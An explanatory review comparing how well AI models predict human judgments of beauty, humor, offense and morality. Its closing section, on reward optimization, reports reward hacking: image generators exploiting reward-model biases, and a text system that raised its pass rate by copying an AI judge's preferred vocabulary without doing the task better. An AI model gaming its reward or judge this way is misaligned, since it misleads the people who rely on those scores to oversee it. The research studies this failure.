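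One question was "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?", and the excuse was that the speaker had stolen the car. All three people and every model rejected it. Two of the people called the excuse irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether you owe the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong". Across all the questions about excuses, people also chose "irrelevant" most often (38 percent of the time), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. When people named a principle behind their answers to these questions, they most often named promise-keeping, which the models rarely chose. For everyday acts, people and models both mentioned harm most, but respect made up 26 percent of the leading models' mentions and 18 percent of people's.

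People often disagreed about reasons too, so the gap between people and models is smaller than these examples suggest. The next table shows how much two raters' sets of principles overlapped, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical), and how often two raters chose the same principle when they could pick only one.

| What they chose | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
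| Principles, everyday acts (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What was wrong with the excuse (same choice) | 63% | 77% | 54% |
| Reason about justice (same choice) | 73% | 76% | 65% |

The last column includes four smaller open models, which lower its figures somewhat if they agreed with people less than the leading models did. The models gave more uniform reasons than people did, and their choices in the card game were also more uniform. Some of the difference may come from how they read the list, since an excuse that mentions a theft can be both irrelevant and morally wrong. The five raters all had broadly Central European backgrounds, and people from elsewhere might have given different reasons.

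A second study has a larger human sample and a clearer result. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used an earlier experiment about a physician who learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the physician's character and four possible motives from 1 to 6. The next table shows how much reporting the fraud changed each rating, using the sample of 125 people who read about it as a recent event in their own team.

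| Rating | Change among people | Range of changes among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both judged that reporting the fraud reflected well on the physician and showed a sense of duty. Every model also rated the whistleblower as more eager to help others, but people did not. People suspected somewhat more hostility in the whistleblower, and no model raised its hostility rating as much as they did. In four of the five models, hostile motives also had less effect on judgments of character than in people.

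Wu and Dreher report that models' average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95 in this version of the story. Each correlation uses only four averages, one for each action the physician might take, and can be high despite a serious error. One model had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost equally.

Neither study shows how a model reached its verdicts, since the reasons it generates may not be the ones that produced them. But those reasons do suggest where its verdicts might differ from people's. For example, breaking a promise to a friend who has died hurts nobody and leaves nobody feeling disrespected. A model that has learned to classify only harm and disrespect as wrong would find the act acceptable, though a person who cares about promises might not.

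### When people disagree

Real dilemmas divide people more than most of these scenarios do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote the posts to make them harder for models to recognize from training data. For each dilemma, they asked ten models for a verdict as many times as people had commented, then compared how often people and models found the behavior acceptable.

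The average difference was 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. It was small when at least 90 percent of people agreed, but about 34 points for the GPT models when people were almost evenly split. Much of that pattern follows from the method, because a model that always gives the same verdict will be off by 50 points when people split evenly, and by at most 10 points when at least 90 percent agree and its verdict matches theirs. The models often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable". Mixing answers from several models reduced the difference a little, but telling a model to answer as someone of a certain age and gender did not. Such descriptions also had only a weak effect on predictions of beauty and offensiveness.

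The models' explanations were also less varied than people's. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 82 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for people's ten most common values.

Other studies have found the same tendency toward one firm answer. Models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tended to settle on a single recommendation for who should receive a kidney, even when people persistently disagreed. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision, but not always in the right cases. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. People's preference for saving humans over animals was 0.6 and GPT-4's was above 0.9, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (absolute preference).

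A model that gives the same verdict every time may still contain information about how much people disagree. Dillion and colleagues asked models for the proportion of people who would give each rating, or for the average and standard deviation. Both methods recovered the range of human answers better than asking the same question many times. The models were fairly good at predicting how much people's ratings would vary, but poor at estimating how far off their own ratings were.

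Even the majority verdict is hard to predict on dilemmas chosen to be difficult. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on cases where someone has a good reason to break a moral rule, such as smuggling illegal medicine for a sick person. They surveyed 132 people about 20 of the cases and sorted each verdict into breaking the rule, keeping it, or no clear preference. The best model from each company matched people on only 35 to 65 percent of cases, while random guessing would match on about 33 percent. With only 20 cases, a single case changes a model's score by five percentage points, so the ranking of models is unreliable, but these models all scored far below the 88 percent that leading models reached on ETHICS.

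Sauter and Schirmer also changed details of the cases. People were on average 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule when doing so would help their own family instead of strangers. Spelling out the good consequences moved people by only 8 points, but for most models it had the largest effect of any change. A model's agreement with people on the basic cases was a poor predictor of whether it would respond to these changes as they did.

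All these comparisons treat the human answers as the standard. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, instead estimated how reliable each rater was. Their raters marked which moral concerns a text expressed, not whether acts were wrong, using the five categories of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The data included over 250,000 labels from nearly 700 people, who often disagreed. For news articles, two people gave the same answer about a particular concern only about 67 to 72 percent of the time.

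The method is Bayesian. It begins with an estimate of how common each label is, then multiplies in the probability that each rater would have answered as they did if the label were correct. Suppose 30 percent of texts express a concern about care, and raters notice it 47 percent of the time but also report it in 10 percent of the texts that lack it. (These rates are close to the averages in the study.) If one rater says yes and two say no, the weights are

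concern present: 0.3 × 0.47 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.040

concern absent: 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.057

so there is still a 41 percent chance that the concern is present. A majority vote would have recorded a plain no.

Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually ranked among the top quarter of raters when measured against these estimates. They missed 19 percent of the moral concerns in the texts, while people missed 53 percent, but they had a higher false alarm rate (16 percent, compared with 10 percent for people). GPT-5 mini, tested only on the news articles, was closer to the average rater on several concerns.

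The calculation assumes that every text has one correct label and that raters who disagree with it are mistaken. That is plausible when raters are deciding whether a writer is appealing to loyalty. But when they are deciding whether an act is wrong, the calculation would count people who consistently hold a minority moral view as unreliable, which perspectivist modeling tries to avoid. So the study shows that models are good at recognizing moral language, but not that they make better moral judgments than most people.

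### Other countries and the average American

Moral attitudes also differ between countries. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models with two international surveys about issues such as divorce, abortion and tax evasion. GPT-4o's estimates correlated with national averages at 0.50 for the World Values Survey (55 countries) and 0.62 for a Pew survey (39 countries). Llama 3.3 70B's correlations were close to zero on both surveys, and those of the older Llama 2 70B were −0.33 and −0.60.

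These figures are hard to interpret. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a number, but scored the open models by whether they assigned a higher probability to a sentence like "In Japan, divorce is ethical" than to its opposite, which may be a poor measure of what a model has learned. They also counted missing answers to the World Values Survey as 0 on a scale from 1 to 10, so a country where many people declined to answer would look stricter than it is. Finally, the correlations combine differences between countries with differences between issues, so a model could get a positive score without having learned how countries differ, if it had learned that people everywhere accept divorce more readily than terrorism.

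Even within one country, newer models do not always come closer to people's average moral judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compares 21 models with a national sample of Americans on 116 short descriptions of bad behavior, each written to show a violation of one kind of norm. The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as the Americans did, but most models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. For nearly every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American average than smaller and earlier ones.

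Loyalty showed the largest gap. In one loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. The gap may be because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which AI companies deliberately train models to value. The human ratings also come from a 2015 study, and American attitudes may have changed since.

The researchers asked the models how wrong each act was, not how wrong Americans would think it was. A model could predict the American average exactly and still give a different answer. The growing distance therefore suggests that companies are training models toward particular values, but it is weak evidence that the models have become worse at predicting other people's values. To test whether they have, researchers would need to ask each model both questions about the same acts.

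## Whether difficulty rises from color to morality

If difficulty rose steadily from color through beauty and humor to morality, researchers could estimate how well a model would do on moral questions by testing it on jokes and insults. But most studies cover a single concept and use their own raters, items, rating scale and models, so differences between their scores reflect differences between the studies as much as between the concepts. A few researchers have compared several concepts more fairly by measuring them in the same way, though none has covered all six.

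### Humor and offense in the same texts

Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, collected 10,000 short English texts and had 20 people rate each one for humor and offense. Four-fifths of the texts were tweets, and the rest came from a collection of jokes on the website Kaggle. The raters were Americans aged 18 to 70, and each text had five raters from each of four age groups. They said whether the writer meant the text to be funny and, if so, how funny it was from 1 to 5. They also said whether the text was generally offensive, meaning that it targeted people for belonging to a group or would probably offend many people, and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 5.

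About 50 teams then trained systems to predict the average ratings. The table shows how much the raters agreed with each other, and the systems' root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical prediction error in points on the scale. The baseline is a BERT model that Meaney and colleagues trained briefly.

| | Humor | Offense |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.12 | 0.52 |
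| Error of the baseline | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Error of the best team | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Best team, tweets only | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Best team, Kaggle jokes only | 0.45 | 0.76 |

Raters agreed more about offense than about humor, and the best team's error was smaller for offense overall, but on the Kaggle jokes it was larger. More than 60 percent of the tweets had an average offense rating of 0.1 or less, so a system that called every tweet inoffensive would rarely be far off. Fewer than 10 percent of the Kaggle jokes were rated that low, partly because Meaney and colleagues had picked half of them for making fun of groups that hate speech often targets. When they drew samples of tweets and jokes with a similar spread of offense ratings, most of the difference in error disappeared.

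A better yardstick is the error from giving every text the same score. For a typical joke, the humor ratings had a variance of 1.79. An alpha of 0.12 means that about an eighth of all the variance in humor ratings comes from differences between jokes, which works out at 0.25. Each average also contains noise from the 10 to 20 people who rated the text as a joke. The spread of the averages is therefore about

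√(0.25 + 1.79/n), or about 0.6 for n between 10 and 20

so a system that gave every joke the same middling score would have an error of about 0.6, less than the baseline's 0.80. (The baseline's error was 0.91 on tweets but only 0.48 on Kaggle jokes. It may have learned to give low scores to tweets that weren't jokes, which the test left out.) Beating that baseline by 38 percent is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The best team's error of 0.50 implies a correlation with average funniness of very roughly 0.5 to 0.6, similar to the estimate of about 0.5 for *New Yorker* captions.

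For offense, the published figures give only a lower limit on the correlation. About 42 percent of texts had an average rating of zero and the others averaged at least 1.02, so the standard deviation of the averages must be at least 0.50. An error of 0.41 then implies a correlation of at least 0.57, and probably much higher. Offense ratings are also more reliable than humor ratings. If alpha is treated as the correlation between two raters, a perfect model would correlate with the average ratings at about 0.98 for offense and 0.77 to 0.86 for humor.

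The difference in agreement is partly due to scoring. Meaney and colleagues calculated humor ratings only for texts that most raters took to be jokes, but calculated offense ratings for every text, with "not offensive" counting as zero. The many harmless tweets on which nearly everyone chose zero therefore raised agreement about offense. Raters agreed just as readily about which texts were jokes, with an alpha of 0.74. If "not a joke" had counted as a humor rating of zero, the published figures imply a variance of about 2.4 across all humor ratings and about 1.4 among ratings of the same text, so

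alpha ≈ 1 − 1.4/2.4 ≈ 0.4

This rough estimate suggests that most of the gap between 0.12 and 0.52 comes from leaving out the easy cases for one concept and keeping them for the other.

The teams also had to predict which jokes would divide the raters, and they learned almost nothing about this. The top F1 was 0.630. Five of the leading teams scored 0.624, with an accuracy of 45 percent, which is exactly what a system would get by calling every joke divisive. Noise may explain some of this failure, because 20 ratings give only a rough idea of how much people disagree. Language models have predicted fairly well how much moral ratings vary, but those models were much newer.

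Irony caused some of the largest errors in predicting offensiveness. The best systems often rated jokes as too offensive when they started like a racist riddle but ended with a harmless answer. Models from 2026 would probably get more of these right. The raters also agreed little about how funny the jokes were, and better models would not change that.

### How people's tastes differ

Agreement scores measure how much people differ but not in what way. Suppose most people prefer figurative paintings to abstract ones. One person might share this preference but hold it less strongly, while another might prefer abstract paintings. A model of the average response would exaggerate the first person's preference but get the second person's backwards.

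Higashi tested which kind of difference is more common, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters, plus two smaller collections. The method represents each item as eight numbers and predicts a person's rating as a weighted sum of them, as in the beauty predictors. It has four versions, each allowing people to differ in more ways than the one before.

| Version | What can differ between people | Example |
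|---|---|---|
| Average only | Nothing | Everyone likes figurative art to the same degree |
| Same direction | How much each quality matters | One person cares about it a lot, another hardly at all |
| Reversible | Also which end of a quality people prefer | Someone likes abstract art better |
| Item quirks | Also responses to single items | Someone dislikes one portrait for no general reason |

If w is the average weight on a quality, the same-direction version gives each person a weight of w × m, where m is always positive. The reversible version uses w + d, where d can be positive or negative and large enough to change the weight's sign. The last version adds a separate number for each person and item. If predictions stop improving after some version, people probably don't differ much in the ways the later versions allow.

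To predict a new person's ratings, an encoder network first summarizes a few ratings from that person in four numbers, which set the person's weights. The table compares the average response with the same-direction version. Its last column shows how often the model correctly predicted which of two items the person preferred when the items' average ratings were almost tied. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

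| What people rated | Correlation using the average | Correlation using personal weights | Ratings used per person | Near-ties predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, SCUT collection | 0.78 | 0.78 | 500 | 55% |
| Faces, London collection | 0.59 | 0.62 | 20 | 57% |
| Odors | 0.51 | 0.51 | 100 | |
| Photographs, AADB | 0.48 | 0.50 | 100 | 66% |
| Artworks, LAPIS | 0.44 | 0.55 | 100 | 62% |
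| Jokes, Jester | 0.34 | 0.40 | 50 | 54% |

The average response predicted individuals' ratings best for faces and worst for jokes. When many people rate each item, squaring the correlation in the second column gives the approximate correlation between two raters, so the 0.34 for jokes implies about 0.12. That matches the alpha in Meaney and colleagues' dataset, even though the jokes, raters and rating scale were different, so the low agreement about funniness is probably not just a result of which jokes, raters or scale were used.

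The rest of the order is less certain. The two face collections differ by 0.19, more than London faces differ from artworks or artworks from jokes. SCUT has 5,500 faces and London only 102, all photographed from the front with neutral expressions, so the SCUT faces may vary more in attractiveness. The SCUT raters may also have had more similar tastes.

For faces, people differed mostly in how much weight they gave the same qualities. Allowing reversals added only 0.001 to the correlation in the London collection. A flexible model can hide some reversals by representing the same quality twice with opposite signs, so Higashi also estimated each rater's weights directly. None of the 60 SCUT raters and only 1.6 percent of the London raters had overall preferences that ran against the majority's.

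Reversals were common for the artworks in LAPIS. Raters differed mainly in how much they preferred figurative art to abstract art, and 28 percent leaned the opposite way from the majority. The preferences formed a single hump rather than two separate groups, centered only 0.62 standard deviations from zero on the majority's side. A bell curve with that center puts about 27 percent of people on the other side of zero, so this mild overall preference is enough to explain the size of the minority.

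This minority was much smaller in another sample, XPASS-Vis, whose 129 raters were mostly university students and had judged 2,345 of the same artworks. There, 3.1 percent of raters had overall tastes that ran against the majority's, compared with 9.6 percent in LAPIS. (This measure is stricter than the one behind the 28 percent, which concerned only the main difference between raters.) Allowing reversals raised the correlation by 0.007, compared with 0.021 in LAPIS. Cutting LAPIS down to 129 raters did not remove its reversals, so sample size does not explain the difference. Culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale might, but Higashi could not tell which.

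The same 129 people also rated several kinds of picture, so their ratings can be compared directly. The average response predicted their individual ratings at 0.48 for art, 0.48 for landscapes and 0.43 for fashion. These people disagreed about art no more than about landscapes, so even among judgments of beauty, the order of difficulty depends on who is rating.

People agreed least about jokes, but the analysis found few reversals, and allowing for reversals raised the correlation by only 0.004. This evidence is weaker than the result for faces because the method could easily have missed some reversals. The median person had rated only 70 usable jokes, and weights estimated from half of a person's ratings agreed poorly with weights from the other half.

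Some of the disagreement about jokes seems to reflect stable tastes that the eight numbers don't capture. A simpler method ignored the text of the jokes and compared each person's ratings with other people's, much as a shopping site recommends products. With 50 ratings per person, it improved on the average response by about 0.10, while the same-direction version improved on its own average-only version by 0.056. With 100 ratings, the simpler method improved on the average response by about 0.13. A model therefore needs many ratings from a person, and perhaps many other people to compare them with, before it can learn that person's sense of humor.

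Raters also disagreed a lot about how pleasant odors were, but by contrast, even 100 of a person's ratings did not improve predictions of that person's other ratings. When people smelled the same substance again, their departures from the average correlated at only 0.31 with their earlier ones. With only 55 raters, the analysis could have missed a small amount of learnable taste. Still, two concepts can have similarly low agreement because people have stable differences in taste about one and rate the other inconsistently, and training on a person's own ratings will help only with the first.

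How people differ also matters for the dispute about learning values. If people care about the same things to different degrees, a model of the average is wrong only about how much each person cares, as in the 60–40 split between comfort and novelty. But if many people want the opposite of what the majority wants, following the average gives them the wrong thing, which is closer to what pluralists fear. Judgments of faces fit the first case fairly well, while judgments of art in the LAPIS sample partly fit the second.

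Higashi had no data on offensiveness or morality. Conservatives and liberals rank swearing and racist posts differently, but both groups could find both offensive and give them different weights. People also reach opposite verdicts on moral questions, such as whether to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners, but they can do so while all valuing mercy and justice, if they weigh them differently. Applying Higashi's analysis to moral ratings could test whether different weights are enough to explain such disagreements.

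### People whose views are unusual

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, compared raters instead of concepts. They assembled 46 English datasets covering humor, disgust, offensiveness, hate speech, social norms and other subjects, and trained 15 algorithms on each to predict individual raters' labels. They then looked for what made some raters harder to predict than others.

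Raters whose labels differed more often than average from other people's labels for the same texts were harder to predict. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5 percent of the scale's squared range, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 3.3 percent. On a scale from 0 to 4, this would turn a typical error of 1 point into one of about 1.2 points.

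Training these algorithms on individual labels hasn't removed the disadvantage for people with unusual opinions. Part of that disadvantage is almost automatic, because an algorithm that had learned only the average response would also do worst on people far from it. Some of those people may also have answered carelessly, so the result doesn't prove that unusual but consistent views are hard to learn.

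Higashi's art results are more encouraging. The quarter of LAPIS raters whose weights most opposed the majority's gained 0.035 from the reversible version, compared with 0.009 for the quarter with the fewest reversals. A personal model can therefore help unusual people more than typical ones, even if its predictions for them remain less accurate.

Lowmanstone and colleagues also expected the algorithms to do worse on people who had supplied fewer labels, but found no significant effect. More labels from the same person might still help, since they compared different people, who may have differed in other ways. When Higashi gave an algorithm more ratings from the same person, the correlation for art rose from 0.52 with 20 ratings to 0.55 with 100, and the correlation for jokes rose from 0.38 with 20 to 0.40 with 50. Gains this small may be hard to detect in a comparison between people.

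The study is little help in ranking concepts by difficulty, because its main analysis removed differences between datasets to compare the people within each one. Its closest data to moral judgment are also limited, because raters were predicting other people's morals when they said how widely a norm is held, from "no one believes" to "universally true". The 15 algorithms also did not include prompted language models, which cost too much and performed no better in early trials.

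### The concepts side by side

The next table gives the most comparable figures from research on each concept. "Two raters" means the correlation between two people's ratings or a similar chance-corrected measure. The other columns give a model's correlation with the average response and with one person's ratings. An empty cell means no study provided a comparable figure.

| Concept | Two raters | Average response | One person |
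|---|---|---|---|
| Color similarity | | 0.89 | |
| Beauty of faces | 0.48–0.58 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Beauty of artworks | 0.20–0.24 | 0.82 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Disgust at pictures | | 0.86–0.96 | |
| Disgust label in text | | 0.24–0.29 | |
| Offense | 0.52 | at least 0.57 | |
| Funniness of jokes | 0.12 | about 0.5–0.6 | 0.40 |
| Morality, clear scenarios | 0.77 | 0.95–0.99 | |
| Morality, reworded scenarios | 0.24 | 0.46–0.64 | |

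The figures for offense and humor in the average column are the estimates worked out above. The figures for two raters judging moral scenarios are also estimated, from published averages and standard deviations. The columns do not form a proper ranking, for several reasons.

The reliability ceiling depends on the number of raters. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.75 for the average of five raters and 0.98 for the average of 100. A concept can therefore look harder just because fewer people rated each item.

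The choice of items can affect measured difficulty more than the concept does. Clear moral scenarios have the highest scores in the table, but a small change in wording lowers the scores for morality to around those for art and jokes. The clear scenarios were mostly obvious cases, while the tweets in MD-Agreement were chosen to be divisive. No concept has a natural set of items, so it is hard to say which set shows its true difficulty.

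The scale and the measure of agreement also differ. Alpha, unlike a correlation, is lower when some people rate everything more harshly than others, so the 0.52 for offense would probably be higher as a correlation, which would widen the gap between offense and art.

Most research on beauty uses pictures, while most research on humor, offense and morality uses text. Disgust is the only concept here with ratings of both, and its scores for the two are very different, though its text labels mostly recorded what the writer seemed to feel. Beauty could therefore seem easier to learn than humor partly because pictures are easier to learn from than words. However, captions alone predicted the beauty of photographs at up to 0.76, so text is not always a handicap.

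Finally, the beauty and humor figures come from models trained on ratings from the same kind of people who supplied the test ratings, whereas most of the figures for color, disgust and morality come from general models that researchers questioned without this training. Training on ratings helped a lot with *New Yorker* captions, and beauty would probably move down the table if it were tested without it.

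The concepts can't be ranked by difficulty from color through beauty, disgust, offense and humor to morality, or in any other complete order. Color's score is no higher than those for disgusting pictures or clear moral scenarios, though color should be the easiest. People agree more about clear moral scenarios than about anything else in the table, even though the proposed order puts morality last. Agreement about beauty also differs more between faces and artworks than it would between many pairs of concepts.

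The low position of jokes has the best support. Raters who judged the same texts agreed less about funniness than about offense, although the scoring exaggerated the gap. Jokes also had the weakest consensus in Higashi's comparison. This applies only to how funny a joke is, since people agree well about whether something is a joke.

How much people agree about the particular items seems to be a better guide to difficulty than the name of the concept, but it isn't enough on its own. Raters agree about as much on art as on reworded moral scenarios, at about 0.2, yet models predict the average response to art much better. The art models had trained on thousands of rated artworks, while most of the models in the moral study had no comparable training. Oogiri is another exception, because people agreed fairly well about which answers were funny and untrained models still failed. So a model's success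 with beauty or failure with jokes is not a good reason to expect the same result on contested moral questions.

Photographs would allow a proper comparison of all six concepts, because one picture can be colorful, beautiful, disgusting, funny or offensive and also show someone doing wrong. Researchers could choose several hundred without looking for clear cases, have the same people rate each one on all six scales, and repeat some ratings to measure noise. They could then train one model on equal numbers of ratings for each concept. None of the datasets that Higashi analyzed even has the same people rating both faces and artworks.

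## What happens when a system optimizes a learned concept

The studies so far tested models on jokes, pictures and remarks that researchers had chosen. Developers also use such models as reward models, training a second system to produce whatever scores highly. Even if the reward model's scores correlate well with people's ratings of ordinary items, the second system can still find items that the reward model badly overrates, because such items may be too rare to affect the correlation.

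### Choosing the highest score

Let an item's score be U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error unrelated to V. Suppose V and X both follow bell curves centered on zero, and U correlates with V at 0.9. The squared correlation, 0.81, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value. The average true value of items with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = 0.81u

On average, therefore, 81 percent of a very high score is true value, and the other 19 percent is error that happened to raise the score. These percentages are the same at every score, so raising the cutoff keeps producing better items.

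Even a mediocre model helps under these assumptions. The best model of *New Yorker* captions correlated with the votes at about 0.5. Out of a week's 6,000 captions, the caption it scored highest would typically rank around 190th with voters. If the correlation were 0.9, that caption would rank second or third.

Rare but large errors can undo this. Suppose most scores lie between −2 and 2, but one picture in 10,000 has a purple haze that adds 10 points to its score without changing its true value. On a random sample of pictures, the correlation between score and true value falls only from 0.900 to 0.896. The table shows the average true value of the picture with the highest score.

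| Pictures to choose from | No haze | One in 10,000 has the haze |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Someone who picks the highest-scoring picture out of 10,000 ends up with a worse one than someone who picks from 100, because the larger set probably contains a hazy picture, which would score higher than all the others.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more general results about when it applies. They call an error heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error, so raising the required score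 eventually brings the average true value of the chosen items back down to that of a random item. But if the error is light-tailed, like a bell curve, and independent of true value, the average true value keeps rising.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models for language, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is only partly reassuring, because they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case where large errors tend to occur with low value. In that case, selecting for high scores drives true value toward zero, the lowest possible level, which is worse than choosing at random.

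A system that creates new items can also produce some unlike any that people rated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong optimization pushes outputs into regions where the reward model had few training examples, and that superficial features that usually accompany quality then dominate the score. However, a system can find a scoring error without producing very unusual outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt change that raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by making the system copy the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

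### Training image generators to score well

The best-documented experiments concern beauty. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. To make the pictures more attractive, developers generate pictures from a list of prompts, score them, and adjust the generator to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The scorer may be the Aesthetic Score, a small network that works on CLIP features, or a preference model such as HPS or PickScore, which learned from people's choices between pictures.

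Optimizing a learned concept usually works at first. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to score well on their own preference model and tracked PickScore, which they didn't use in training. Both scores rose early on, but PickScore later stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, because the preference model tended to give pictures of people higher scores. It also drifted toward animation when the prompt didn't ask for realism. The preference model could also give a higher score to an attractive picture that missed part of the prompt than to a plainer one that followed it.

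Other preference models have different biases. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that training on HPSv2 favors reddish tones, training on PickScore favors purple images, and training on ImageReward favors overexposed ones. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that generators trained on preference models often settled into a few styles, colors and visual templates.

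Some of this sameness may remain even if the model predicts the average response perfectly. Such a model still gives its highest scores to whatever is most popular, so a generator that maximizes those scores will neglect everything else. In LAPIS, more than a quarter of raters leaned the opposite way from the majority on figurative and abstract art, and this generator would serve them badly.

The damage can also be easy to see. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on several scores. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colors. Training on the score from an object detector, which checked whether the requested objects were present, produced simple scenes built around those objects. Every score they tried led to broken shapes, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs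 and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then made 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had such defects and one without them. The Aesthetic Score was higher for the one without them in only 42 percent of pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time, and a result this low would be unlikely by chance, so training on this score may encourage some defects. HPS did little better than guessing, at 53 percent.

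The damage from training depends on more than the score the model reaches. In *Explore or Converge?* (August 2026), Yan, Peng and colleagues used several methods to raise the Aesthetic Score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 5.5 to about 6. They then compared the results on other automatic measures, all scored so that higher is better.

| Training method | Aesthetic Score | Preference (ImageReward) | Variety | Match to prompt |
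|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.51 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.243 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.239 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.244 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.232 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 5.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.244 |

Yan and colleagues' method achieved roughly the same gain as TDPO without losing any variety, while TDPO lost a fifth. As the picture forms, their method first rewards getting away from pure noise, then the Aesthetic Score together with exploration, and finally staying close to what the original generator would have drawn. When they pushed the score further, quality largely held until the score neared 7, then slipped a little. That threshold applies only to their method, since some of the others had already done clear damage at 6.

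### What people thought of the pictures

Most of these comparisons use one model to check another, and the two may share errors. Shen and colleagues used human raters instead. They used several methods to train FLUX.1-dev, a strong open image generator, to raise HPS, and had ten trained annotators and three experts evaluate pictures for 500 prompts. The last two columns give the share of ratings that were "excellent".

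| Training method | HPS | Aesthetic Score | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 5.87 | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.90 | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 5.73 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 6.02 | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| SRPO (Shen and colleagues) | 0.289 | 6.19 | 40.5% | 29.4% |

The three existing methods raised HPS, but people gave top marks to fewer of the resulting pictures. ReFL and DanceGRPO also raised the Aesthetic Score, so a developer relying on these two scores would have thought the pictures had improved.

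SRPO did much better with human judges while leaving the HPS score unchanged. It scores each picture twice, once with a word for a desirable quality, such as "realistic", added to the prompt and once with a word for an undesirable quality. It then trains the generator to increase the difference between the two scores. If HPS favors red pictures regardless of the prompt, making a picture redder raises both scores equally, so the bias cancels out. Researchers must know which quality the pictures lack, so part of the improvement comes from their judgment rather than the reward model.

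Optimization can also improve pictures. For *Z-Reward* (2026), professional annotators compared pictures from a generator before and after training on a newer reward model that reasons about each picture. The trained version had a net preference of 41.3 percent, a measure of how much more often annotators judged its picture better than worse. *NoiseTilt* (2026) describes a way to raise the Aesthetic Score while each picture is being generated. Of the methods compared, it also gave the best results on two other quality scores. Even in Hong and colleagues' study, where training on HPS produced broken shapes, it raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45.

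None of these experiments quite produces the maximally face-like image Soares asked for, because the researchers stopped long before reaching the highest possible score. The results fall between what the two sides expected. Most of the pictures remained recognizable, and many improved, but people's favorites were often not the highest-scoring ones.

### How well the remedies work

A common precaution is to penalize the new system for straying from the original one. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

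KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the new system's probability of producing output x and Q(x) is the original's. Training then maximizes the average reward minus a constant times this distance.

Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed error in the reward can make the KL penalty ineffective. For example, suppose a system behaves normally except that once in 100,000 attempts it produces an output that scores a million. Its average reward rises by 10, but its KL divergence from the original system hardly changes if such outputs were not too rare in the original. They observed light-tailed scores, which suggests that this failure is uncommon so far.

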